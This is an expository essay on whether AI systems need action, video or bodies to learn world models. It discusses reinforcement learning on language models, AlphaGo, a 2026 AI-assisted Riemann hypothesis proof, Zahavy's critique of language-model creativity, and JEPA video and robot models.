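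The result requires records that show somebody experimenting, since a list of successful outcomes would not teach the procedure, and a learner that can act later. It does not resolve Sutton's complaint about weights, because the agents kept what they discovered in their memory of the current episode rather than in their weights. But it does show that a system that learns from records can do more than repeat what they contain.

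In *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts the results of its actions. Their proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose that pushing a cup makes it fall with some unknown probability. An observer lets an agent choose between two goals for 100 pushes, either that the cup falls at most k times or that it falls more than k times. The agent has to commit to one goal with its first action. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, so its choice switches at some point as the observer raises k. If it switches at about k = 30, the agent is behaving as if the probability is 0.3. More pushes give a more precise estimate, so an agent that handles longer goals must contain a more accurate model. An agent that pursues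 only immediate goals need not contain a model.

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. It also assumes that the rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A kitchen meets none of these conditions exactly. For example, an agent that breaks a cup cannot return to the state in which the cup was whole. The agent must also be nearly as good as possible at the goals in question.

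Within those limits, the theorem supports Sutton and LeCun's view that general competence requires predicting consequences. It does not support the claim that a learner must acquire this ability by acting, because the proof concerns what an agent contains, not how it was trained. If a text-trained model were competent at enough long tasks, the theorem would be evidence that it had a world model in Sutton's sense.

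### The kittens in the carousel

*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963) describes the best-known experiment on seeing without acting. Richard Held and Alan Hein kept ten pairs of kittens in darkness for their first weeks. Most of the pairs then saw a lit, patterned environment only during three hours a day in a kind of carousel with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, while bars connected to it carried its partner through the same movements in a small gondola. Both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

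After an average of about 30 hours, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and blinked when an object came at them. They also avoided the apparent drop on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens from the gondolas did not do these things reliably.

If the usual interpretation is right, the experiment counts against learning from video alone as much as against learning from text. The gondola kitten in effect watched a film shot by its partner. It saw colour, movement and depth, everything that LeCun's byte counts include, but still could not use them to guide its paws. A larger collection of such films would have had the same defect, because the kitten's own movements would still not have controlled what it saw.

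Later researchers have doubted that interpretation. All three tests require a kitten to respond with its body, so a kitten that saw the drop clearly but had not learned to connect sight with movement could still fail. Held and Hein reported that the gondola kittens behaved normally after 48 hours of running around a lit room. They improved so quickly that passive viewing may have already taught them a good deal that they could not yet use. Similarly, a text-trained model that improves rapidly once it can act may have already learned a good deal from text that it could not yet use.

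The gondola kittens may also have stopped paying attention, because nothing they saw depended on what they did. Walk, Shepherd and Miller (1988), in *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens*, tested this by giving dark-reared kittens something interesting to watch. Kittens that could not walk around but watched toy cars racing on a track later avoided the deep side of the visual cliff.

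## What reinforcement learning adds to a text-trained model

The passive kittens caught up once they could move around on their own. A language model gets its first real practice at acting after pretraining, when developers give it problems and reward correct answers.

### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training with verifiable rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes several answers to the same question, eight in some of their experiments, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Training adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

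In GRPO, a widely used version of this method, the size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Leaving out a rescaling step, the change in the weights is proportional to

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ln p(yᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer yᵢ, r̄ is the group's average reward, and ∇ln p(yᵢ) is the change that would make yᵢ more probable. If one of eight answers is right, the average is 0.125, so the change for the right answer is multiplied by +0.875 and the change for each wrong answer by −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

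The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If each answer has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, at least one of eight will be right 57% of the time. In a training step with 128 questions and eight answers to each, the model learns from about 73 of the questions. If the chance is 1 in 10¹², all 1,024 answers in the step will almost certainly be wrong. The first success would take about a billion steps on average, or almost 1,900 years at one step a minute.

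Such low chances are normal for a learner that starts from nothing. Suppose a solution has twelve steps and the learner guesses each step correctly one time in ten. It then gets the whole solution right one time in 10¹². If studying human solutions raises the chance at each step to 83%, it gets the whole solution right 0.83¹², or about 11%, of the time. Correct solutions are then frequent enough that rewarding them can improve the learner further.

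Models also learn facts slowly from rewards. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* notes that a model learns on the order of one bit from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. If a model is right one time in ten, checking its answer supplies 0.47 bits on average. By the earlier estimate of 2.9 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of human text supply 29,000 bits, although many of those bits are noise.

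### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's programs for the board game Go surpassed a top human player both with and without human games to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, described in 2017, began with random moves and trained without any human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

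That score exaggerates the benefit of ignoring human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search method. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which shared most of these improvements but started from human games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design solely to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

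AlphaGo still surpassed human players after learning from human games. In the second game against Lee, it played an excellent move that it estimated a human would choose only one time in 10,000. Patel concludes that human data is not necessarily harmful, but that it stops helping much at a large enough scale.

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner. Two players who move at random each win about half the time, so the reward is never rare, and because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves as it does. Theorem proving has no built-in opponent, and a random string of symbols almost never proves anything interesting. The rules of Go also fit into a small program that can simulate millions of games exactly and determine who won each one. Nobody has a comparable simulator for advising a client or running a hospital. AlphaGo Zero therefore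 shows that a program can learn a closed game without human data, but it gives little reason to expect that a program could learn law by starting from random text.

### New abilities or better selection

A model that solves more problems after this training may have learned to do something new. Or it may already have been able to write the solutions, and now writes them more often. Yue and colleagues tried to tell the difference by giving the base model, the one from before the training, many more attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

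1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem on a test 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The trained model will do much better than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but worse when each gets many.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
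|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Of 25 very hard school problems that a base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. In programming, passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

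The base models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have written those solutions themselves. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning selects from the base model's existing abilities and even narrows their range. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve more problems, however many attempts it was given. In these experiments, imitation added abilities and reinforcement learning did not, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

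The result may not hold for longer or better-designed training. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks solved some problems that its base model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the conclusion, in its case for training with a curriculum, which arranges problems so that the learner always has some chance of success. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

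With a curriculum, reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a problem that it had no realistic chance of solving at the start. A guesser solves the twelve-step problem one time in 10¹², but a developer could show the model the first eleven steps and reward it for finding the last, which it does one time in ten. Once the model does this reliably, the developer shows only the first ten steps, and so on until the model can solve the whole problem. At each stage, training selects answers that the model already produces fairly often.

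Whether the base model "already had" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with astronomically many attempts, even random token choices would produce a correct solution. They used at most a few thousand, so their finding is meaningful for the models they tested, but it does not set a limit on what many rounds of such training could achieve.

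### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859, roughly, that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, an article in the Hindustan Times, reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

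The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for an analogous but easier problem. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. The article credits Alpöge with finding a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

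The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that separately. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. A machine-written version in ordinary mathematical prose is more than 250,000 pages long.

No training text contained this proof, and much of it was beyond the expertise of the person who guided the work. The proof therefore shows that a system that starts from human writing can go beyond existing human results, at least in a field where a program can check the answers exactly. It is also consistent with Finzi and colleagues' point that new theorems can require more computation but no more data.

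Expert guidance was important in this case, but other results needed less of it. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. The model produced the main idea, which mathematicians then verified. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems, which combined language models with Lean, solved nine more of Erdős's problems on their own, including two that had been open for 56 years.

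None of this shows what text alone could achieve, because leading models of 2026 have also learned from images and had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and a proof checker can reject every false step. Reinforcement learning and checking probably contributed a lot to a proof about prime numbers, while images probably contributed little, since nobody can see or touch a prime number. A critic could still argue that a model with only pretraining would have failed, but that would be a limit of pretraining, and developers now train models further.

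### When nature has to check the answer

Sutton exempts mathematics because its consequences can be calculated, so results like these do not rebut his argument. A model today could not work out how a drug affects the liver from anything it can look up or calculate.

*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist on the website Science 2.0, makes the same distinction. A proof settles a question in mathematics, but a consistent physical theory may describe a universe that isn't ours. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit and predicted that starlight would bend near the Sun by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. Astronomers had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to test this prediction.

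Quantum gravity, which would combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, illustrates the difference. IO+ reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal in November 2026 after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens for the project. Other physicists had mixed reactions, and one called it a publicity stunt. Lean had settled the Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier, but no program could do the same for this proposal, because physicists lack the experimental evidence to choose among existing theories of quantum gravity.

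Language models can still correctly predict things about nature that they were never shown. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The models produced some of the correct answers exactly, although the answers in the tests dated from after their pretraining data ended.

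The models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this with a statistical rule called Good–Turing estimation. If 20 of the 100 facts in a sample occur only once, roughly 20% of further facts will probably be new. A model that reflects its data accurately will therefore put about that much probability on statements it has never seen, some of which are discoveries and the rest errors.

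If the plausible statements that a model proposes are true with average probability γ, then

discoveries / errors = γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5, the model produces one error for each discovery, and at γ = 0.1 it produces nine. A proof checker can easily discard the nine errors in mathematics, but in materials science somebody may have to make all ten materials to find the discovery.

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that AI systems should do more of this checking themselves. It proposes agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more. AlphaProof fits Patel's view at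 least as well as Sutton's, since it started with human work before learning from experience. The method would be much slower in medicine or climate, because a patient's heart takes weeks to respond to a treatment, while a proof checker may take seconds.

### Can a language model jump?

Sutton's objection concerns how a system tests an idea. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, argues that language models cannot come up with the most important ideas to begin with. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, bases the argument on three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. A broken cup can illustrate all three:

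- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Cups that fall on stone break, and this cup fell on stone, so it broke.
- Induction finds a rule from cases and their results. Many cups fell on stone and broke, so cups that fall on stone break.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and looks for an explanation. There is a broken cup on the stone floor, so perhaps it fell.

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that they can do ordinary abduction, such as matching a patient's symptoms to a known disease. But Zahavy thinks they cannot invent an explanation that has no precedent in language. Einstein called this step a jump from experience to new axioms.

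General relativity is Zahavy's main example. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added Vulcan to its model instead of changing its account of space and time.

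Einstein's route to general relativity began with what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. If the person lets go of a hammer, it stays alongside them as if both were at rest. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, by contrast, sees released objects drop to the floor as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating what a body would feel, and that a system confined to text cannot do this. He suggests giving AI systems world models in which they can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

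Zahavy concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed the theory by two years. His proposal about bodily experience covers only the physical sciences, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute it.

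The example of the falling observer is less clear-cut than it looks, because Newton's theory already implies what the observer would see. A body's acceleration a in a gravitational field of strength g follows from

mᵢ × a = m_g × g

where mᵢ is the mass that resists acceleration and m_g is the mass that gravity acts on. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to about one part in a billion, so a = g for the person and the hammer alike, and neither moves away from the other. A model could calculate this from a textbook of 1900. Einstein's new step was to stop treating the equality as a coincidence and build a theory on it. Imagining the sensation helped Einstein take that step, but this doesn't prove that nobody could take it without the sensation.

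### Replies to Zahavy

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) answers with the example of Max Planck. In 1900, Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Nothing in classical physics suggested such units, and Planck had no bodily experience of them. He took the mathematics from Ludwig Boltzmann's way of counting the arrangements of atoms.

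Balani and Panda present this step as a response to a contradiction, which arose because classical theory implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. Historians generally give more weight to new measurements. Planck had already found a formula that fit them and was trying to explain it. If the historians are right, data played a larger part than Balani and Panda allow. Either way, the case counts against the claim that a new axiom in physics needs a simulated body.

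Their own explanation is that a system gives up a rule only when being wrong has physical consequences for it, and that a language model with fixed weights faces none. This may be true of a model in use, but during reinforcement learning a wrong answer does have a consequence, because it changes the weights.

They also summarize two other replies. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction, starting from quantum field theory. That theory did not exist in 1915, so the example shows that another route exists but not that anyone could have taken it then. Farmer argues that some discoveries consist of recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same, which can be done on paper. Einstein's identification of the two kinds of mass may be an example.

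Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the question in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They gave 14 language models incomplete mathematical structures to fill in, with rules that exclude the most natural answer. In their simplest puzzle, the model has to describe a hidden set that includes one marked element. The natural answer is a set containing only that element. But the rules require an operation that leaves the marked element in place, moves something else, and restores the original arrangement when applied twice. A one-element set fails because it has nothing else to move, and a two-element set fails because the unmarked element could only move to the marked element's place, which is taken. The answer is a set of three elements, in which the operation swaps the two unmarked ones.

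Without the extra rules, three of the leading models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, they found the correct structure in 159 of 162. Across all the models, only one of 13,300 attempts gave the excluded answer. Language models can therefore abandon a default answer and construct a different one. However, the researchers supplied the rules that excluded the default and specified the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself that something was wrong with Newton's theory, and Shi and colleagues leave the study of that ability to future work.

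*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that historical examples need care, because much of what looks like scientific judgment about famous discoveries can be memory. A language model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory, reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them. Relativity was the only historical case it still got right every time, and its formula is recognizable under any names. The study tested a single fairly small model, with only 60 trials per condition.

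### Models that have read only old text

According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested in February 2026 training a system on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. The cutoff is meant to prevent the system from recalling the theory from its training data. Patel, summarizing Sutton's position, had predicted that a language model trained on the data of 1900 would not come up with relativity from scratch.

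No published model is a fair test of this. In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model of this kind they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, less than 1% of the 30 trillion tokens in LeCun's estimate for a modern model. Einstein's theory was already well known by 1931, so they tested the model on something newer, computer programming. After seeing a few examples of Python code, it could write some correct programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples.

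In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the function that decodes the message. This only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign, but the model had to recognize that decoding reverses encoding. Larger versions improved slowly at programming but remained far behind models trained on the web.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training is difficult. Some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany got into the model, probably because its training text included modern introductions and wrongly dated documents. Levine and colleagues also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers when they trained it to hold conversations. A model that appeared to discover relativity after such training might only have picked up a hint from these later sources.

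*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* comes closer to Hassabis's test. Its developer pretrained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test, and a later one did better. But the developer chose those observations knowing which discoveries they had led to, whereas Einstein's difficulty, according to Zahavy, was that nobody had given him a list of failures to explain.

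*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) also tested whether a model could arrive at a much older idea, that the Earth moves around the Sun. It trained a model of 110 million parameters on a restricted set of texts and then on astronomy that put the Earth at the centre. It found no evidence that the model could reason its way to the idea, but a model that small has trouble writing coherent text on any subject.

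Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text may be available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even with modern textbooks in its training data, the original ChatGPT often failed at school algebra. A model trained on this text could therefore fail to discover relativity because it reasons poorly, so its failure would not show that it needed a body.

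## What training on images, video and robots adds

Researchers can train models on images, video and robot movements and measure what they learn. This tests more directly whether a body would help, which a model trained on old text cannot show. Some of the best-known attempts use JEPA, LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels.

### How JEPA works

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that Meta trained while LeCun worked there. Each training step has four parts:

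1. A program cuts a video clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each lasting two frames, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers, its encoding.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these encodings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the hidden blocks' encodings.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the copy's encodings.

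If the copy encodes a hidden block as (0.8, 0.1) and the predictor outputs (0.6, 0.2), the error is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. (The numbers are invented, and real encodings are much longer.)

The error would fall to zero if the encoder gave every block the same encoding, such as (0, 0), but the encodings would then contain no information about the video. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 treats the copy's encodings as fixed targets, so training cannot reduce the error by making the targets easier to predict. The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's, so the targets change slowly.

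This works in practice, but Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, point out that nobody has proved it prevents collapse. They replace the predictor and the slow copy with a penalty on encodings that are not spread out. Their method measures the encodings along many random directions and checks whether the values in each direction form a bell curve. Identical encodings would all fall on one point, so the penalty would be large. When they trained both methods on the same small collection of videos, theirs matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation.

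They also discarded 95% of the blocks in each clip at random. This reduced the computation needed for training and raised the encoder's accuracy at recognizing objects in photographs from 33.9% to 47.6%. Evidently, most of a video is redundant enough that a learner can do without it.

### Why LeCun avoids predicting pixels

According to The Next Web, LeCun argues that a network trained to predict the next frame pixel by pixel produces a blurry average. Suppose that a drop of milk is equally likely to land to the left or right of a cup. A pixel on the left will then be white (1) half the time and dark (0) half the time. If the network predicts the value x, its average squared error is

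½(1 − x)² + ½x²

which is smallest at x = ½. The network therefore predicts a grey smear on both sides of the cup, although no real future looks like that. A language model avoids this problem by giving each possible token its own probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame. JEPA can leave the position of the drop out of its encoding and keep the fact that the milk spilled.

Modern video generators avoid the blur in another way, by producing one sharp future at a time instead of an average, but they still have to produce every detail of it. Sergey Levine explained to Patel why this is a problem in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. With a camera pointed out of a window, a learner could spend all its effort on the physics of the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. Text is already mostly about what people care about, which fits the finding that raw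 pixels contain little learnable structure per token.

JEPA only partly solves Levine's problem, because it keeps predictable information, which may not be useful. For example, the slow drift of a cloud is easy to predict but doesn't help a robot wash a cup. Levine expects the robot's task to determine which information matters.

### From internet video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The videos don't record the motor commands a robot would need to do what they show, so the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failures and had no rewards or labels. The new predictor is an action-conditioned world model in LeCun's sense. It takes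 the encoding of the current scene and a movement of the arm, and outputs the encoding of the next scene.

To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The program then looks for the actions a that minimize

distance = |P(z, a) − z_goal|

where z is the encoding of the current scene, P is the predictor and z_goal is the encoding of the picture. It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, tries more like them, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

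The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training recordings. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained by behaviour cloning. Octo learned first from over a million recorded episodes, then from the full collection that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from. The table gives the average success rates from ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
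|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 learned from far less robot data, but its video training and ability to plan seem to have more than made up for that. In the table, picking up and placing an object looks easier than grasping it because the robot received two extra pictures of intermediate stages for the pick-and-place task. Grasping a box required the gripper to open to just the right width, which the model often got wrong.

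In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then adapted to the same kind of robot recordings. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and it never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting encodings, at least for planning. But Cosmos was so slow that it could evaluate only a tenth as many candidate actions, which may explain part of the gap.

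The system had other weaknesses. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked, and the predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went. The system also needed a photograph of the goal, which is an awkward way to specify a task such as cleaning a kitchen.

### Tests of intuitive physics

Experimenters can test a video model much as they test infants' surprise at impossible events, by measuring whether its prediction error rises when something impossible happens. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues compared an earlier V-JEPA model's prediction errors on pairs of videos, such as one in which an object passes behind a screen and reappears and one in which it vanishes. On the IntPhys test, the error was larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. Models that predicted pixels, and multimodal language models that answered in words, did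 little better than chance.

Success on simple scenes did not carry over well to harder ones. On IntPhys 2, a 2025 test with more complex scenes, most models scored near chance, while people were almost always right. According to The Next Web, LeCun says that AMI Labs' newer video models can already detect impossible events in video.

Another test uses pairs of nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so guessing between the two answers would succeed 25% of the time. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder, which was trained on a million hours of video, to a language model. The combination scored 44.5%, the best result at the time for a language model of about 8 billion parameters. People score about 93%. Training on video therefore gave the model useful visual knowledge, but its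 grasp of everyday physics remained far below a person's.

### The models of 2026

More robot data helps considerably. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, combined 23 public collections of recordings from 12 kinds of robot. These contain 15,022 hours of video, counting each camera separately, and 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over 100 times as many as V-JEPA 2 had. The researchers trained predictors of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and found that the error followed a scaling law:

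error = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and the other constants describe how fast the error falls. Models with lower error also planned better in simulation. Only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve the simulated tasks that required handling objects and planning beyond the most direct route to the goal.

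Success on a real robot arm also rose with model size. Predictors with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. All of them used the same fixed encoder, so the improvement came from better prediction of the effects of actions, not from better perception. The larger predictors could also work from one picture of the final result, without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2 was given.

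LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes it as a Paris company that launched in January 2026 and publishes its research. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts RoboJEPA as AMI's work, but most of RoboJEPA's authors list Meta as their employer.

The clearest AMI result so far concerns planning over longer periods. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a stack of world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below and passes it intermediate goals. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal about 82 steps away. French Tech Journal reports that using three levels raised its success rate from 18% to 73%. Dividing the task into stages helps in the same way as it does with the twelve-step solution that a learner will almost never guess in one go.

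LeCun is also an author of *LeWorldModel* (2026), a JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. According to French Tech Journal, it has about 15 million parameters and plans 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained models. AMI researchers have also applied JEPA to driving and to financial data. None of this research yet shows a machine with the abilities of a house cat, a standard LeCun often uses.

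Some physical tasks may also require more than sight. For example, neither books nor videos show very well whether a grip will hold. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) adds information about touch to a model of this kind and compares the result with a newer version of V-JEPA 2 on 50 attempts to grasp and lift an object. The touch model succeeded 86% of the time and the video model 54%. Both succeeded in 25 scenes, only the touch model in 18, and only the video model in two. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur about once in 2,500 experiments.

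### Text, images and video in one model

Robot experiments cannot show how training on video would affect a language model. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University that LeCun co-wrote, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained single models from scratch on text, captioned images, video and recordings of movement. The models learned to predict the next token of text and to reconstruct images from noisy versions. Most earlier multimodal models began as language models, which made it hard to tell where their abilities came from.

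In the largest comparisons, every model trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and the multimodal ones also trained on about as many visual tokens. The visual data barely changed how well the models predicted text. On web text, adding video made the model slightly better, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse, apparently because captions are written differently from most web pages. On a second collection of text that differed from the training data, all the multimodal models did slightly worse than the text-only model.

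The benefit of text for visual tasks was easier to see than the reverse. When Tong and colleagues kept the amount of visual data fixed and added text, the models consistently became better at producing images. They suggest this is partly because people request images in words. Models also answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of ordinary text, video or captioned images than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

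The study also tested a simple world model. The model received four views from a moving robot and a movement written as text, and had to predict the next view. A program then used these predictions to plan a route. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of another kind of data did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Video was the most useful addition, but captioned images and plain text also helped. In a larger mixture, using 1% navigation data worked nearly as well as using a much larger share.

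These results suggest that training on video prepares a model better than training on text to predict what a robot will see, though text helps somewhat. They give little support to the idea that a language model would write better if it had trained on more video. However, a test of text prediction is biased against video, because whatever writers leave out also helps little in predicting what they write.

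By default, Tong and colleagues used a fixed image encoder, SigLIP 2, that had already been trained on images paired with text. Some of the models' information about pictures therefore came indirectly from human descriptions. Models that received raw pixels instead were considerably worse at producing images but only somewhat worse at answering questions about them.

As models grow, the amount of visual data they need also increases faster than the amount of text. For a tenfold increase in computation, the best amount of text increases by a factor of about 3.4 and the best amount of visual data by a factor of about 4.3. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters raises the ideal ratio of visual data to text by a factor of 51. A short experiment with a small model could therefore underestimate what video would contribute to a very large one.

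### Seeing what a child sees

Internet video is a poor match for what a young child sees and hears. A 2024 experiment by Vong and colleagues came closer. It used recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with transcripts of what people said. Xie and Alanwar give the total as 61 hours, about 0.4% of a child's waking hours up to age four.

The model learned to match each video frame with the words spoken at about that moment. It could pick the right picture out of four for a word such as "ball" 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A learner with no built-in knowledge of objects can therefore connect some words to things it has seen after very little experience, which Harnad thought a system of pure symbols could never do. But the model's accuracy was only about 35% on photographs of new objects against a plain background.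 The test covered only names of visible things, and the model was given transcripts, so it didn't have to pick words out of a stream of sound.

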